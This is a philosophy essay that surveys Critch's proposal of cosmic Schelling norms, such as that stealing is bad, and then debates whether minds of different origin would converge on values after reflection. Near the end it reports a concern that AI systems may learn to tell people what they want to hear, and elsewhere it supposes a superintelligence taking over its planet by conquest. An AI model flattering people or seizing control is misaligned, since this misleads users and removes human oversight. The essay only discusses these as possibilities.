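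Economists have already used games of this kind to measure norms. In a 2013 study that Critch cites, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked people to rate how socially appropriate various actions were, and paid them for matching the most common rating. A participant who privately objected to a custom could therefore earn money by reporting that others accepted it. The method measures what people believe their society's norm is, whether or not they agree with it.

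For the cosmic version, Critch replaces *P* with a population *G* that includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. These beings share no landmarks or history, only the question, the ability to reason about one another, and whatever follows from belonging to a civilisation that survived and grew. Critch is making a claim about what real beings would say in an imaginary situation, so nobody has to play the game, and it doesn't matter that distant galaxies could never achieve common knowledge.

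### How numbers can make guessing easier

In the Paris example, two people who can't phone each other both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch varies the example to show how much their coordination depends on what each knows about the other. If one of them has lost her phone but the network still works, her friend may have sent her a time and place and may think she has read the message, so she can't be sure he is guessing too. If both know that the network is down all over Paris, she can be sure he is.

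Ten strangers now join them, and everyone tries to go where the largest part of the group goes. Critch expects most readers to feel more confident about the tower. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose 60 percent of a very large population would choose the tower.

| People drawn at random | Chance that most of them choose the tower |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

People also respond to one another's confidence. Crossing Paris takes time, and some will stay in their hotels if they doubt that anyone else will come. Suppose four of the twelve will go regardless, four will go if they expect at least four others, and four will go if they expect at least eight others. If they all know this about one another, all twelve will go. If nobody had been willing to go regardless, they might all have stayed in.

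Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. As the pool of possible participants grows, each becomes more confident of the obvious answer and more willing to act on it, which makes the others more confident. The process needs a "base case" to start it, such as the tower's fame.

But large numbers help only someone who is already right about what most people would choose, and the participation effect can't supply that first guess. If 40 percent would choose the tower, there is a 98 percent chance that most of the 101 people will be somewhere else. One commenter, a Parisian for most of their life, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures road distances. They also reported that Google's Gemini chose the tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. Another commenter guessed that stranded visitors would meet at an airport.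 If people disagree about what others would do in Paris, they should be less sure about civilisations that nobody has observed.

### The argument about stealing

Critch thinks we can make a good first guess about stealing. He needs a definition that doesn't depend on human customs, so he defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent, or of part of a system, capable of mutual coordination. The violation must be without permission and predictably upset expectations about who controls what. His argument has five steps.

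1. The case for "stealing is bad" is short. Anything that has plans and resources needs some of them to stay where it put them, and stealing prevents that. Even the chemical pathways inside a bacterium have to avoid interfering with one another too much, and programs on a computer have to respect one another's memory. Most civilisations, weighted by population, would therefore develop some norm against stealing.
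2. The case for "stealing is good" is contrived. A civilisation would have to endorse stealing openly, not merely excuse it at times. Each part would then spend resources guarding against every other part, and long-term plans would keep failing. It could work if the civilisation had no separate parts with plans of their own, or if "stealing" meant something different.
3. Intelligent beings who thought about the question would notice that one case is short and general and the other is not.
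4. Anyone trying to match the others would expect them to have noticed too. The answer with the simple argument becomes the obvious one to give, and the participation effect strengthens it.
5. "Bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

The argument doesn't assume private property. Monks who own everything in common still need to know that the grain will be in the store when winter comes.

Critch thinks similar arguments show that killing and lying are bad and that mutually beneficial trade is good. He is more tentative about whether it is bad to punish a man for loving another man. He guesses that the cosmic answer is yes, but many human principles about sex and gender depend on our species' biology and history, so other civilisations would have fewer shared ideas to start from.

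An obvious complaint is that the definition contains the conclusion, since almost anyone would object to a destabilising violation committed without permission. Critch raises this himself and largely accepts it. He replies that the first argument must be nearly trivial if diverse beings are to be expected to find it, and that the interesting part is how they then reason about one another. This is a fair defence of his method, but readers will still learn little that is surprising about stealing.

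The definition's exclusions cause a bigger problem for the proposal. Critch excludes stable predation and parasitism, where everyone already expects the pattern of control, because he wants a norm that many kinds of beings could accept. Suppose the guild takes a tenth of a weak village's grain every autumn without permission, and the villagers have long planned for it. The guild doesn't upset anyone's expectations, so under this definition it arguably isn't stealing. Hume's feeble creatures, who hold their possessions only as long as we let them, would be in much the same position. The norm therefore prohibits sudden seizures more clearly than long-established ones.

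### Norms that work at every scale

The third premise requires groups to extend protection to outsiders, and Critch gives a reason to expect civilisations to see why they should. He calls a norm scale-invariant if it helps civilisations survive, grow or reproduce at larger and larger scales of organisation. A rule against stealing can apply between two herders, between the clan and the guild, and between planets, while the monks' rule against meat has no obvious counterpart between planets.

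Such norms have two advantages in the cosmic game. They help civilisations grow large, and large civilisations contribute more respondents. They can also spread from smaller to larger scales, especially in the form "it is good to have norms against stealing at all scales". A herder who believes this has a reason to stop his own clan from raiding the guild.

However, a norm between groups spreads in this way only if the groups belong to something larger that does well or badly as a whole. A clan will starve or break up if its members rob one another, but a valley may persist even if its groups do. There will also always be some largest scale with nothing above it. In Choi and Bowles's model of early warfare, the winning group's children took over the losers' land, and no larger unit suffered from the fighting.

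Critch admits that aggressive civilisations might expand by conquest, but he argues that civilisations would belong to "meta-civilisations" with norms about how members should treat one another, so threatening another civilisation to seize its resources would still be Schelling-bad. This assumes a great deal about organisations that may not exist. A commenter who found the general argument plausible pointed out that law is harder to enforce at larger scales, so tribes and nations may find it harder than individuals to escape conflict.

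### Robbing insiders and robbing outsiders

A commenter opened the same exchange by objecting that "stealing" covers both stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders. The commenter argued that a civilisation that happily robs outsiders would find the question unnatural. If asked about each kind separately, it would agree that stealing from insiders is bad but could also take "stealing from outsiders is good" to be a Schelling answer.

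Critch replies that robbing another group is stealing at the next scale up, where the groups are members of something larger. He adds that even a people with a narrow morality could follow the argument and see which answer others would converge on. He concedes that if the question were whether it is better to rob insiders or outsiders, the cosmic answer might be "outsiders", but he isn't confident, because such robberies could start wars.

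His reply works for groups of roughly equal strength, and it can work without a meta-civilisation. When the clan and the guild try to agree on a verdict about robbing outsiders, each is an outsider to the other, so both would be better off if they settled on "bad" and acted on it. Either could see this, though each would still be tempted to raid, as in the valley's raiding game.

The reply is weaker where strength is very unequal. A civilisation that nobody can rob loses nothing when robbery between groups is normal, so it has a simple argument for the opposite answer. It might still answer "bad" in the game if it thought most respondents were weaker or less secure than itself. But it would then be predicting their answers, and it could go on robbing them.

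### When a simple argument misleads

The simplest argument may lead to the wrong answer even when there is no stronger civilisation to worry about. Critch illustrates this with an imaginary population that answers a moral question as follows.

| Share of the population | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Easy to understand |
| 20% | Bad | Easy to understand |
| 70% | Good | Hard to understand |

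Eighty percent of these beings think the behaviour is good. But a human who can follow only the easy reasons will see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", and will probably guess that everyone would converge on "bad". If successful civilisations tend to be better at understanding difficult reasons, that guess is probably wrong.

It could also be right, because members of the 70 percent may doubt that anyone else can follow their reasoning. Since they are trying to match the others, they may say "bad" against their own opinion because it has the more obvious argument. The Schelling answer would then be one that four-fifths of the population thought was mistaken.

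Critch accepts that a more complex argument might overturn the simple one about stealing, and nobody can check arguments that are too long for humans to follow. He observes that naive attempts to construct such a counterargument usually fail. He speculates that a mathematical proof might one day rule out counterarguments of any length, but he doesn't offer one. The failure of short counterarguments is some, though not very strong, evidence that long ones would fail too.

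Critch is right that a question can have an answer even when we are uncertain what it is. A two-choice question has a Schelling answer unless the population splits exactly in half, which is very unlikely. But by the same definition, "bad" is the answer even if only 50.1 percent of the population chooses it. If an expedition met one being from such a population, that being would be almost as likely to have answered "good" as "bad".

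### Recognition, endorsement and adherence

Critch distinguishes three things a being can do with a norm: recognise it as the answer others would converge on, endorse it by declaring it good, or adhere to it by making some real effort to follow it. People in the valley could combine these in several ways.

| | Recognises "stealing is bad" as the common answer | Endorses it | Adheres to it |
|---|---|---|---|
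| **A monk who has thought about it** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A guildsman who preaches honesty and cheats strangers** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **The raiders' chief** | Yes | No | No |
| **A tinker who never steals and never thinks about it** | No | No | Yes |

A norm can be the Schelling answer even if very few people follow it. Critch imagines a norm that 1 percent of the cosmic population follows to some extent and benefits from slightly, while almost everyone else has no norm on the matter and practically nobody holds the opposite one. The norm could still be the Schelling answer if it is easy to see why it is more useful than its opposite. He also recalls communities where he grew up in which most people were having premarital sex, but anyone trying to give the same answer as their neighbours would have said it was bad.

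His claim is therefore narrower than a hasty reader might think. He doesn't claim that all beings agree that stealing is bad, since a single dissenting human would disprove that. He doesn't deny that successful civilisations make exceptions, or that a group can gain by invading another. He also doesn't present the cosmic answer as what is truly good. He describes a "terrestrial" version for Earth's inhabitants, which might differ from the cosmic one, and he thinks cosmic norms would favour leaving local populations some freedom to work out their own ideas of goodness.

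People can also converge on an answer out of fear. Another reader of the essay gave the example of asking passers-by in a dictatorship what should happen to an opponent of the regime. The safe answer, and so the one everybody expects, might be execution. Private doubts wouldn't change it, since each person is guessing what others will say in public. Among neighbours, then, a Schelling answer can just as easily reflect who holds power as what would protect people. The problem is less serious for the cosmic version than for the terrestrial one, because distant civilisations would find it harder to intimidate one another.

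### A civilisation that serves one mind

Wei Dai, who also commented on the essay, doubts that every civilisation would care about stealing. When he writes software with AI coding agents, he "kills" and "steals" from them all the time, meaning that he shuts down any agent that is going wrong and reclaims its resources. He imagines a civilisation organised entirely this way, with countless agents serving one superintelligence that has taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Its members might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or the issue might never arise. He concludes that the human norm depends on people having different values and on limits to what anyone can gain by force.

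Critch asked how often the user really interferes with the agent, since it would be strange to call a program a separate agent if someone redirected it after more than half of the text fragments it produced. Wei Dai objected that stealing was just a salient topic for humans. Critch answered that he had started by trying to describe mathematically how an agent differs from its surroundings, not from the human concept of stealing. He had noticed that agents persist only where something tends to respect their boundaries, and "stealing" was the closest English word for taking things across such a boundary.

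These replies deal with the coding agents better than with the civilisation. The civilisation's agents would still need rules about who was using which memory, or they would overwrite one another's work, so it would have something like the order that Critch describes. But the central mind could reassign anything at any moment, and everyone would expect it to. It would therefore have no reason to ask for an owner's consent, which is the important part for the tinker.

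Wei Dai's example also makes it unclear how to count respondents. Critch weights civilisations by population, and a superintelligence that runs a trillion agents might count as one respondent or as a trillion. If it counts as a trillion, a few such civilisations could outvote all the others. But they might still answer "bad" after considering how civilisations with separate owners would reason. Wei Dai has therefore shown that the answer depends on facts about other civilisations that nobody knows, but not that the answer is "good".

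### Who belongs to the cosmic population

The commenter who wanted to split the question also worried that people judge a civilisation's success by how much it resembles their own. The commenter suggested that weighting by resources should give more influence to bacteria, and to single agents that have consumed their home planets. Critch acknowledges the risk of projecting human intuitions onto imagined aliens. To guard against it, he asks which norms a civilisation needs in order to function, rather than guessing what particular aliens value. This helps, but it still requires deciding what counts as a civilisation.

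To make the choice less arbitrary, Critch suggests starting with any mix of minds that seems general enough, asking each mind what mix it would consider general, averaging the answers, and repeating the process with the new mix. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would remain the Schelling answer for each resulting mix, as long as nobody had rigged the original one.

A commenter feared that the process would drift towards minds that think only of themselves. Suppose, for example, that 90 percent of the mix is open civilisations, each of which gives nine-tenths of the weight to open civilisations and one-tenth to self-absorbed ones, while the self-absorbed civilisations give all the weight to their own kind. The open share falls to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) after one round, 73 percent after two and about 31 percent after ten, and it keeps falling towards zero.

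Critch responded that civilisations do better when their members recognise that others exist and do useful work. That is a good reason to expect few self-absorbed civilisations at the start, but it doesn't stop the drift, because the open civilisations keep giving weight to the self-absorbed ones and never get any back. One could halt the averaging early or leave self-absorbed minds out, but then somebody's judgment would again determine the population.

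### Reasons to act on the answer

Suppose that the cosmic answer is "bad" and that everyone can work it out. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, didn't see why he should behave accordingly. He suspected that if people asked whether to follow their own moral sense or the cosmic answer, the cosmic answer would be to follow their own moral sense. He thought the argument for this was simpler, and he saw no need to coordinate with civilisations that don't exist yet. He preferred to act on his all-things-considered morality, which sometimes means following a Schelling point and sometimes pursuing his own interests.

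Critch found this reasonable and asked only that cosmic norms be among the things Habryka considers. Such norms could be useful to agents with almost any goal, because an agent that follows simple and widely recognisable norms has more potential partners and puts fewer resources into hostile relationships. A civilisation that follows them may also look to outsiders like a promising partner instead of a threat. In the discussion, he suggested that humans and AI systems would be less likely to end up in mutually destructive conflict this century if both gave some attention to such norms.

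Critch's reply succeeds because it makes only a modest claim. A consideration can deserve some weight and still be outweighed by a good opportunity for theft. The benefits also come from having partners, so they are smallest for an agent that needs none. He thinks even civilisations that never meet have some reason to care how others would judge them, a theme of his earlier essay "Acausal normalcy", but he wouldn't argue hard that this reason outweighs others.

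One commenter asked whether it is good or bad to exclude beings with no effective power from moral consideration and exploit them without limit, and said the cosmic Schelling answer was "good". Critch speculated that it was "bad", because beings unsure of their future rank would want a norm of mercy as insurance and would expect most others to want it too. He was less sure of this than of his answer about stealing.

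The commenter replied that no powerful outsider had come to make people on Earth behave better. Critch thought that outsiders might already be watching, or might judge humanity when they eventually met it, and pointed out that a norm can be the Schelling answer without anyone enforcing it. He is right about the definition, and most respondents have an understandable reason to say "bad", because they want insurance. It is less clear whether the strong would act on that answer. Critch hopes that a substantial part of the cosmos shows mercy to the powerless, but he isn't at all confident how much of it does.

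## Whether agents of different origin would agree on reflection

A strong civilisation could work out that exploiting the powerless is commonly judged to be bad and still exploit them. It might stop if further thought changed what it wanted. Some philosophers expect careful thought to have this effect on any rational agent, while others expect that a mind with a different origin could think just as carefully and end up wanting something else.

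Both sides are making claims about convergence on reflection, meaning whether agents would value the same things if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. Such convergence requires more than Critch's Schelling answers, which agents only have to recognise. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) proposes asking how far beliefs about what to do converge or diverge as understanding of the world improves, instead of asking whether objective moral facts exist. Believers in moral facts and sceptics can both make predictions about how far those beliefs will converge.

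Participants in this debate still talk past each other because "agents would disagree" can mean that an agent who disagrees with us after full reflection is possible, that one is likely to arise, or that one already exists. A single possible dissenter refutes the claim that *every* rational agent would agree. But someone deciding whether to cooperate needs to know about the agents they are likely to meet, and the mere possibility of a dissenter doesn't show that they are likely to meet one.

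### Smith and Parfit on ideal conditions

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that a person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it were she fully rational, with all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones and a coherent set of desires. He built convergence into the meaning of a reason by holding that fully rational agents would all want the same thing done in the same circumstances. If a raiders' chief and a monk would still disagree about robbing strangers once fully rational, then on Smith's account no moral reason applies to both. His account therefore supports shared moral reasons only if such agents would in fact converge, which an analysis of the word "reason" can't show.

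Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines the historical evidence Smith offered. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights as stubbornly as they now disagree about other matters, and argument helped end those disputes. Smith thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths that are far from obvious but can be known by reasoning alone.

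Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that agreement has grown, but points out that people also come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. At first they gave very different accounts of its movement, but their answers converged once they had to describe it in front of the group. Whole societies have come to agree for similar reasons. Hassan mentions the tenth-century Danes, who had political reasons to adopt Christianity and could see how rich the Christians were.

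If the clan gave up raiding because the guild controlled the only market, the two groups could still base a pact on their agreement. But nobody could infer from that agreement that a distant species would also give up raiding, since that species would never need the guild's market.

Parfit made a more cautious prediction than Smith. In *On What Matters*, he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He meant his Triple Theory to remove one apparent obstacle to this agreement, the disagreement among moral philosophers. His main premise is that most lasting disagreement has a cause these conditions would remove, such as a false belief or a personal stake in the answer.

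Distortion plausibly explains why a slaveholder argues that slavery is just. But if Parfit's defenders could call anyone who kept disagreeing "distorted", no evidence could count against his claim that people would agree on reflection. To avoid this, they would have to identify the distortion without relying on the person's conclusion. Parfit was also talking about people, who share a great deal before they begin to reflect.

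### Huemer on the spread of liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers the most evidence, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He describes a long movement towards liberal values, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country now outlaws slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote.

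His main premise is that these changes fit together too well to be coincidence. Attitudes to war, torture, slavery and women's rights have moved in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every part of the world. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually discovered this, much as astronomers in different countries came to agree about the age of the Earth.

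Huemer argues that natural selection can't explain the trend toward liberal values. If these values helped our ancestors reproduce, it is hard to see why they were so rare for so long. If they didn't help, selection doesn't explain why they are common now. If they began to help only recently, they have spread much too fast for genes to be responsible, since attitudes to racial segregation in the United States changed within decades.

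This is a good argument against a genetic explanation but a weaker one against a social explanation. Huemer objects that social explanations need a separate story for each change, but a single cause could affect several issues at once. Hassan adapts an explanation of this kind from Friedrich Nietzsche, in which the weak favour equality because it protects them from the strong, and then find more and more uses for it. Hassan says the possibility of such an explanation is enough to undermine the realist's argument. It doesn't seem to be enough, because Huemer claims only that his explanation is the best one, so a rival has to be about as good. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, makes the stronger claim that the history fits moral antirealism better.

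Even if Huemer is right about the past, all his evidence comes from one species, whose societies traded with, conquered and read the books of one another. He could answer that moral facts, like astronomical ones, are the same for everyone. Aliens would then converge on them too, if they could reliably detect these facts and cared about what they found.

### Campolo on knowledge and suffering

Michele Campolo makes the boldest claim, that for any conscious agent there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. Campolo's standard for acting morally is not very demanding. The agent has to take others' experiences into account, be fairly impartial about whose they are, and avoid what nearly everyone would recognise as very bad. It must also do so because of its own view of what matters.

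1. An agent that can feel good or bad learns to reason well, because accurate beliefs usually help it get what it wants.
2. When it reflects on its experience, it recognises that extreme suffering matters.
3. It learns that others can suffer in the same way.
4. It concludes that their suffering matters too, and acts accordingly.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which Campolo supports with a thought experiment. In the first version, you are about to suffer terribly, but you can prevent it by pushing a button. In the second, a stranger will suffer instead, and you will feel no guilt if you do nothing and no satisfaction if you help. Campolo expects most readers to push the button both times, and infers that reasoning, not emotion, leads them to do it.

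Every reader is human, and removing the guilt doesn't remove the values people acquired from their families and their evolutionary past. A reader may push the button for the stranger because he was brought up to care about strangers. The test would be more informative if an agent without that upbringing or evolutionary past took it.

Campolo also argues that an agent that thinks nothing matters should admit it might be wrong. If nothing matters, it loses nothing by acting morally, and if suffering does matter, it avoids something terrible, so even a small doubt should be enough reason to act morally. But the same reasoning could support other conclusions, since the agent might be equally unsure whether the survival of its own colony is all that matters. Campolo replies that almost every human tradition has given weight to suffering, while none has thought it supremely important to pile up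 grains of sand, but this is again evidence about humans.

Campolo accepts a more modest version of the claim as a fallback, that some agents act morally because they have come to think it important. This is surely true of some people, but we can't tell from this how many other minds are like them.

### Hive-bees and aliens

Charles Darwin expected any social animal with an intellect like ours to develop a conscience, but not necessarily the same one as ours. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would then, like worker bees, think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

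Darwin had hardly any doubt that people raised like hive-bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers, so he considered moral divergence likely under those conditions. But he was describing the conscience they would start with. Elsewhere in *The Descent of Man*, he says people can see by reasoning that they ought to extend their sympathy from their tribe to their nation and then to all nations. He doesn't say whether bee-like people would also conclude that they ought to spare their brothers.

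In a 1985 essay, the philosopher Michael Ruse asked whether rape would be wrong on Andromeda. A year later, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that it is easy to imagine an intelligent species whose members consider cannibalism or killing their parents highly moral. They thought that ethical principles come from a species' particular genetic history and do not exist apart from it.

An intelligent species of cannibals is easy to conceive, which shows that it is possible. To show that it is likely, Ruse and Wilson would have needed some idea of how often evolution produces one, and no one has yet found an intelligent species on another planet. Their view of ethics implies that a species with a very different history would probably begin with different rules, but that doesn't settle whether it would keep them after reflection.

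### Street's evolutionary argument and Caligula

The American philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to think that agents' origins would still influence their values after reflection. In a 2006 paper, she argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and that moral realists have to say how this influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth. If there is one, realists have to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation for parental love, for example, is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants. In her view, reflection offers no independent way to correct the influence of selection, because people can only test some of their values against others, and selection has affected them all.

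If Street is right, species with very different histories are likely to diverge in their values, but this is less likely for species that both raised their young slowly and survived by sharing food. Huemer would exempt some values from her argument, such as belief in the equal worth of all people, because it goes against the favouritism towards relatives and members of one's own group that we would expect from evolution.

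Street also defends the possibility of an "ideally coherent Caligula", an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer, has made no mistakes of fact or reasoning, and has no desires that conflict with his cruelty. Street accepts that he would have good reason to torture people, but emphasises that he would have to be very unlike a real human being. The actual emperor presumably had fears and attachments that conflicted with his cruelty.

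Caligula may therefore be a case of divergence. He is a serious problem for Smith and Campolo, who have to say that he has overlooked something, and it is hard to say what. Parfit could allow for a few such characters and still be right about nearly everyone, so the problem is less serious for him.

### Intelligence, goals and persuasion

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

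The thesis is only that advanced AI systems could have strange goals, though people often cite it as evidence that they will. Bostrom notes that it might be true even if there were moral facts that motivated anyone who fully understood them, because a machine could be superb at planning without understanding those facts. The thesis is therefore compatible with Smith's view, since Smith's fully rational agent has to do more than plan well. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disagrees with Bostrom about which goals a superintelligence is likely to have. He thinks it would pursue a goal that made sense within its understanding of the world and of itself.

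The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument would persuade every possible mind. Minds are physical systems, so for any mind that an argument persuades, there could be a second one built in the same way, except that it does the opposite at the moment when the first is persuaded. If describing a mind takes up to a trillion bits, there are also about 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds, and a single exception makes a claim about all of them false.

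Yudkowsky is right that a mind could reject human morality, but a mind could also reject logic. It could accept "if it rains, the pass floods" and "it is raining" and never conclude that the pass will flood. We don't expect aliens with such minds to visit us, because they would have trouble building a ship. If minds that rejected human morality had similar trouble, they might be rare too.

None of these arguments shows that agents actually diverge after reflection, because nobody has observed an agent that has finished reflecting. People disagree now, and national values have on the whole moved apart since the 1980s, but we can't infer from either fact what fully informed people would think.

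### Testing the replies on the bees

Defenders of convergence can reply that minds are produced by evolution or built by other minds, not drawn at random from all possible minds, and that those that can't cooperate are unlikely to become numerous. One contributor to an online forum imagines one society that values paperclips above everything and another that values staples above everything. Both would probably prohibit stealing, since theft would slow production.

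The hive-bees are a good test of this reply because they cooperate so well. A colony can have tens of thousands of workers, and a worker will die defending it. Drones, the males, eat stored honey but gather none. After the mating season, the workers drive them out or kill them, which leaves more food for the winter. Selection would probably weed out Caligula, who couldn't keep an ally, but in the bees it has favoured both close cooperation and the killing of brothers.

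Selection may also restrict artificial minds less than evolved ones. A company could copy a program a billion times because it was useful, whatever its goals, so a strange mind could become common without having to earn anyone's trust.

Another reply is that much disagreement rests on error or self-interest. This also seems true of many human disputes, but it does little to explain the bees. Imagine a worker bee that can think as well as any philosopher. She knows exactly how much honey is left and how much the drones will eat. She isn't selfish in any ordinary sense either, since she would give her life for the hive.

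The worker bee might still not know what it is like for a drone to starve outside in the cold. Campolo would expect her to spare her brothers once she knew. She might, but many herders have watched animals die and still eat meat, so knowing may not be enough to change what she does.

The bee's answer may depend on why she kills. If she kills only to help the hive survive, she has no reason to continue once it has more honey than it can use. Her disagreement with humans would then come partly from her circumstances. Hume's Athenian father, who exposed his child to spare it from poverty, might likewise have kept the child if he had been rich. But if she thinks the killing itself is sacred, as Darwin's phrase suggests, a surplus of honey will not change her mind.

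Bees like these and the herders could still make a pact in which the herders leave the hives alone and the bees don't sting. Each side already protects some of its own members, and neither would need to approve of the other's way of life. But the pact would not make the drones any safer. If the herders objected to that, the bees could reply that herders slaughter most of their bull calves.

### "Convergence and Compromise"

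In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse consider how much moral agreement to expect in the distant future. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might affect the future, published the essay. Following an earlier essay in the same series, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They compare reaching one of these futures to sailing to a small, faraway island.

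They distinguish cases by how many people aim for the island. In the most hopeful case, which they call WAM-convergence (for "widespread, accurate and motivational"), most people with power come to hold the correct view of what makes a future good, and this view motivates them. In partial AM-convergence, only a minority does, perhaps as few as one in a million people, weighted by how much power they have. In the remaining case, nobody aims for the island.

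The motivation they have in mind is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A monk who feeds travellers has this motivation if he would do something else instead once he learned that it was better. He doesn't have it if he feeds them simply because he wants them fed, even if feeding them is best.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think WAM-convergence is unlikely. They grant that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure ultimately matters, and another thinks only the satisfaction of desires does. Today both want a cure for malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a life of undifferentiated bliss and the second for a life full of ambitions, and each would think the other was wasting resources. A small difference in values can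 lead people to increasingly different goals as technology lets them pursue those values further.

They are also less impressed by moral progress than Huemer is. Liberal values may have spread by historical accident, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have an incentive to conform. None of these causes would necessarily persist once machines do most of the work. Much past progress also came from people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens, which humans kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't protest, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

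Superintelligent advisers might help, because they could correct factual errors and bad reasoning. But people choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, and may not want advice that overturns it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that greater wealth would make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, yet they give away only about $50 billion. Some people might also keep wanting more for themselves however much they had, even to the point of collecting galaxies.

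Their main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, people may well come to the same moral beliefs, but the truth could be so strange that they don't want to act on it. If believing it would force them to act, they may prefer not to find out. If moral realism is false, there is no independent truth to lead people to the same views. To agree, they would have to answer many questions the same way, including which experiences are best, how to weigh one good against another, and how far to let reflection take them from their original views. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which kinds of mind enjoy it most.

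This argument is convincing for reaching the island, where small disagreements can lose most of the value. A pact needs much less agreement. The bliss-seeker and the person of many ambitions both have reason to want a rule against killing, and the rule doesn't have to describe the best possible life. The general agreement on useful goods that MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside is close to what the proposal requires. Their warning still applies to an agent with very advanced technology, which may no longer need others' restraint.

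### Humans, aliens and machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which kinds of being would agree with one another under good conditions.

| | Humans agree with one another | Aliens and AI systems agree with humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost no convergence** | No | No |
| **Human convergence** | Generally | Generally not |
| **Broad convergence** | A fairly large share | A fairly large share |

The middle possibility is a common view, but they think it is less plausible than it looks. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. If something leads humans there, it is probably a feature of the world, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and it should affect other minds too. A contributor to an online forum reached a similar conclusion and, though quite unsure, guessed 40 percent for the first possibility, 15 percent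 for the second and 45 percent for the third.

Their argument depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Humans may not have enough in common to choose the same ideal future out of billions, but they may have enough to agree that parents shouldn't kill healthy children to save food. The bees might not agree even with that. It is still quite plausible that humans would converge on rough rules like this one and aliens would not, which would give a pact among humans a firmer basis than one that included everybody.

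### What bargaining might achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. People with different moral views can each give up what matters less to them. For instance, one group could turn the Milky Way into a pleasant place by ordinary standards, while another fills the remaining galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Groups could also combine their aims. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings that have both. Superintelligent systems might help by finding such deals and making contracts unbreakable.

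Trade works less well between groups with "linear" preferences, meaning that they consider twice the resources twice as good, however much they already have. Two such groups with different aims may have little to offer each other. If the correct moral view is linear, much depends on how many resources its supporters start with. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the general population. If one person in 100,000 is an altruist, then about one in 10,000 people with linear preferences is, and these are the people competing for the same galaxies.

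Threats could do more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over some land. Even if the animal lover gives in, he is worse off than if the two had never met, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. The table shows what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect if people spend a small but meaningful share of future resources on carrying out threats.

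| How the correct moral view measures value | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Good has an upper limit, and bad things count about as much as good ones | Likely |
| Good has an upper limit, and bad things count much more | Unlikely |
| Good has an upper limit, and good and bad are totalled separately | Unlikely |
| Good has no limit, and bad things count about as much as good ones | Uncertain |
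| Good has no limit, and bad things count much more | Unlikely |

If people could prevent such threats, the prospects would be poor only for views with linear preferences. Trade can also fail because a few people hold all the power, or because a majority bans what a minority values most. Considerations like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from under 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent.

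Bargaining of this kind already requires some of what co-protection would provide. The animal lover can trade safely only if the other side won't threaten to harm what he cares about to get better terms. A rule against such threats would greatly benefit almost everyone, including people who disagreed about everything else.

### Replies to MacAskill and Moorhouse

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume without argument that people would arrive at correct moral views through reflection. If people instead detect moral truth through a moral sense, a machine without that sense could reflect forever without finding it. The criticism is fair and also applies to Smith and Campolo. Answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said he saw no strong reason why AI systems couldn't engage in genuine moral reasoning.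 He was more worried that they would learn to tell people what they wanted to hear, because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like and so can't easily train a machine to do it.

The same response argues that moral trade matters only in a rather special situation, where some people but not most have the correct view and those people have significant power. This makes the conditions sound stricter than they are, because Forethought counts a minority as small as one in a million. Preventing threats seems harder than finding such a minority.

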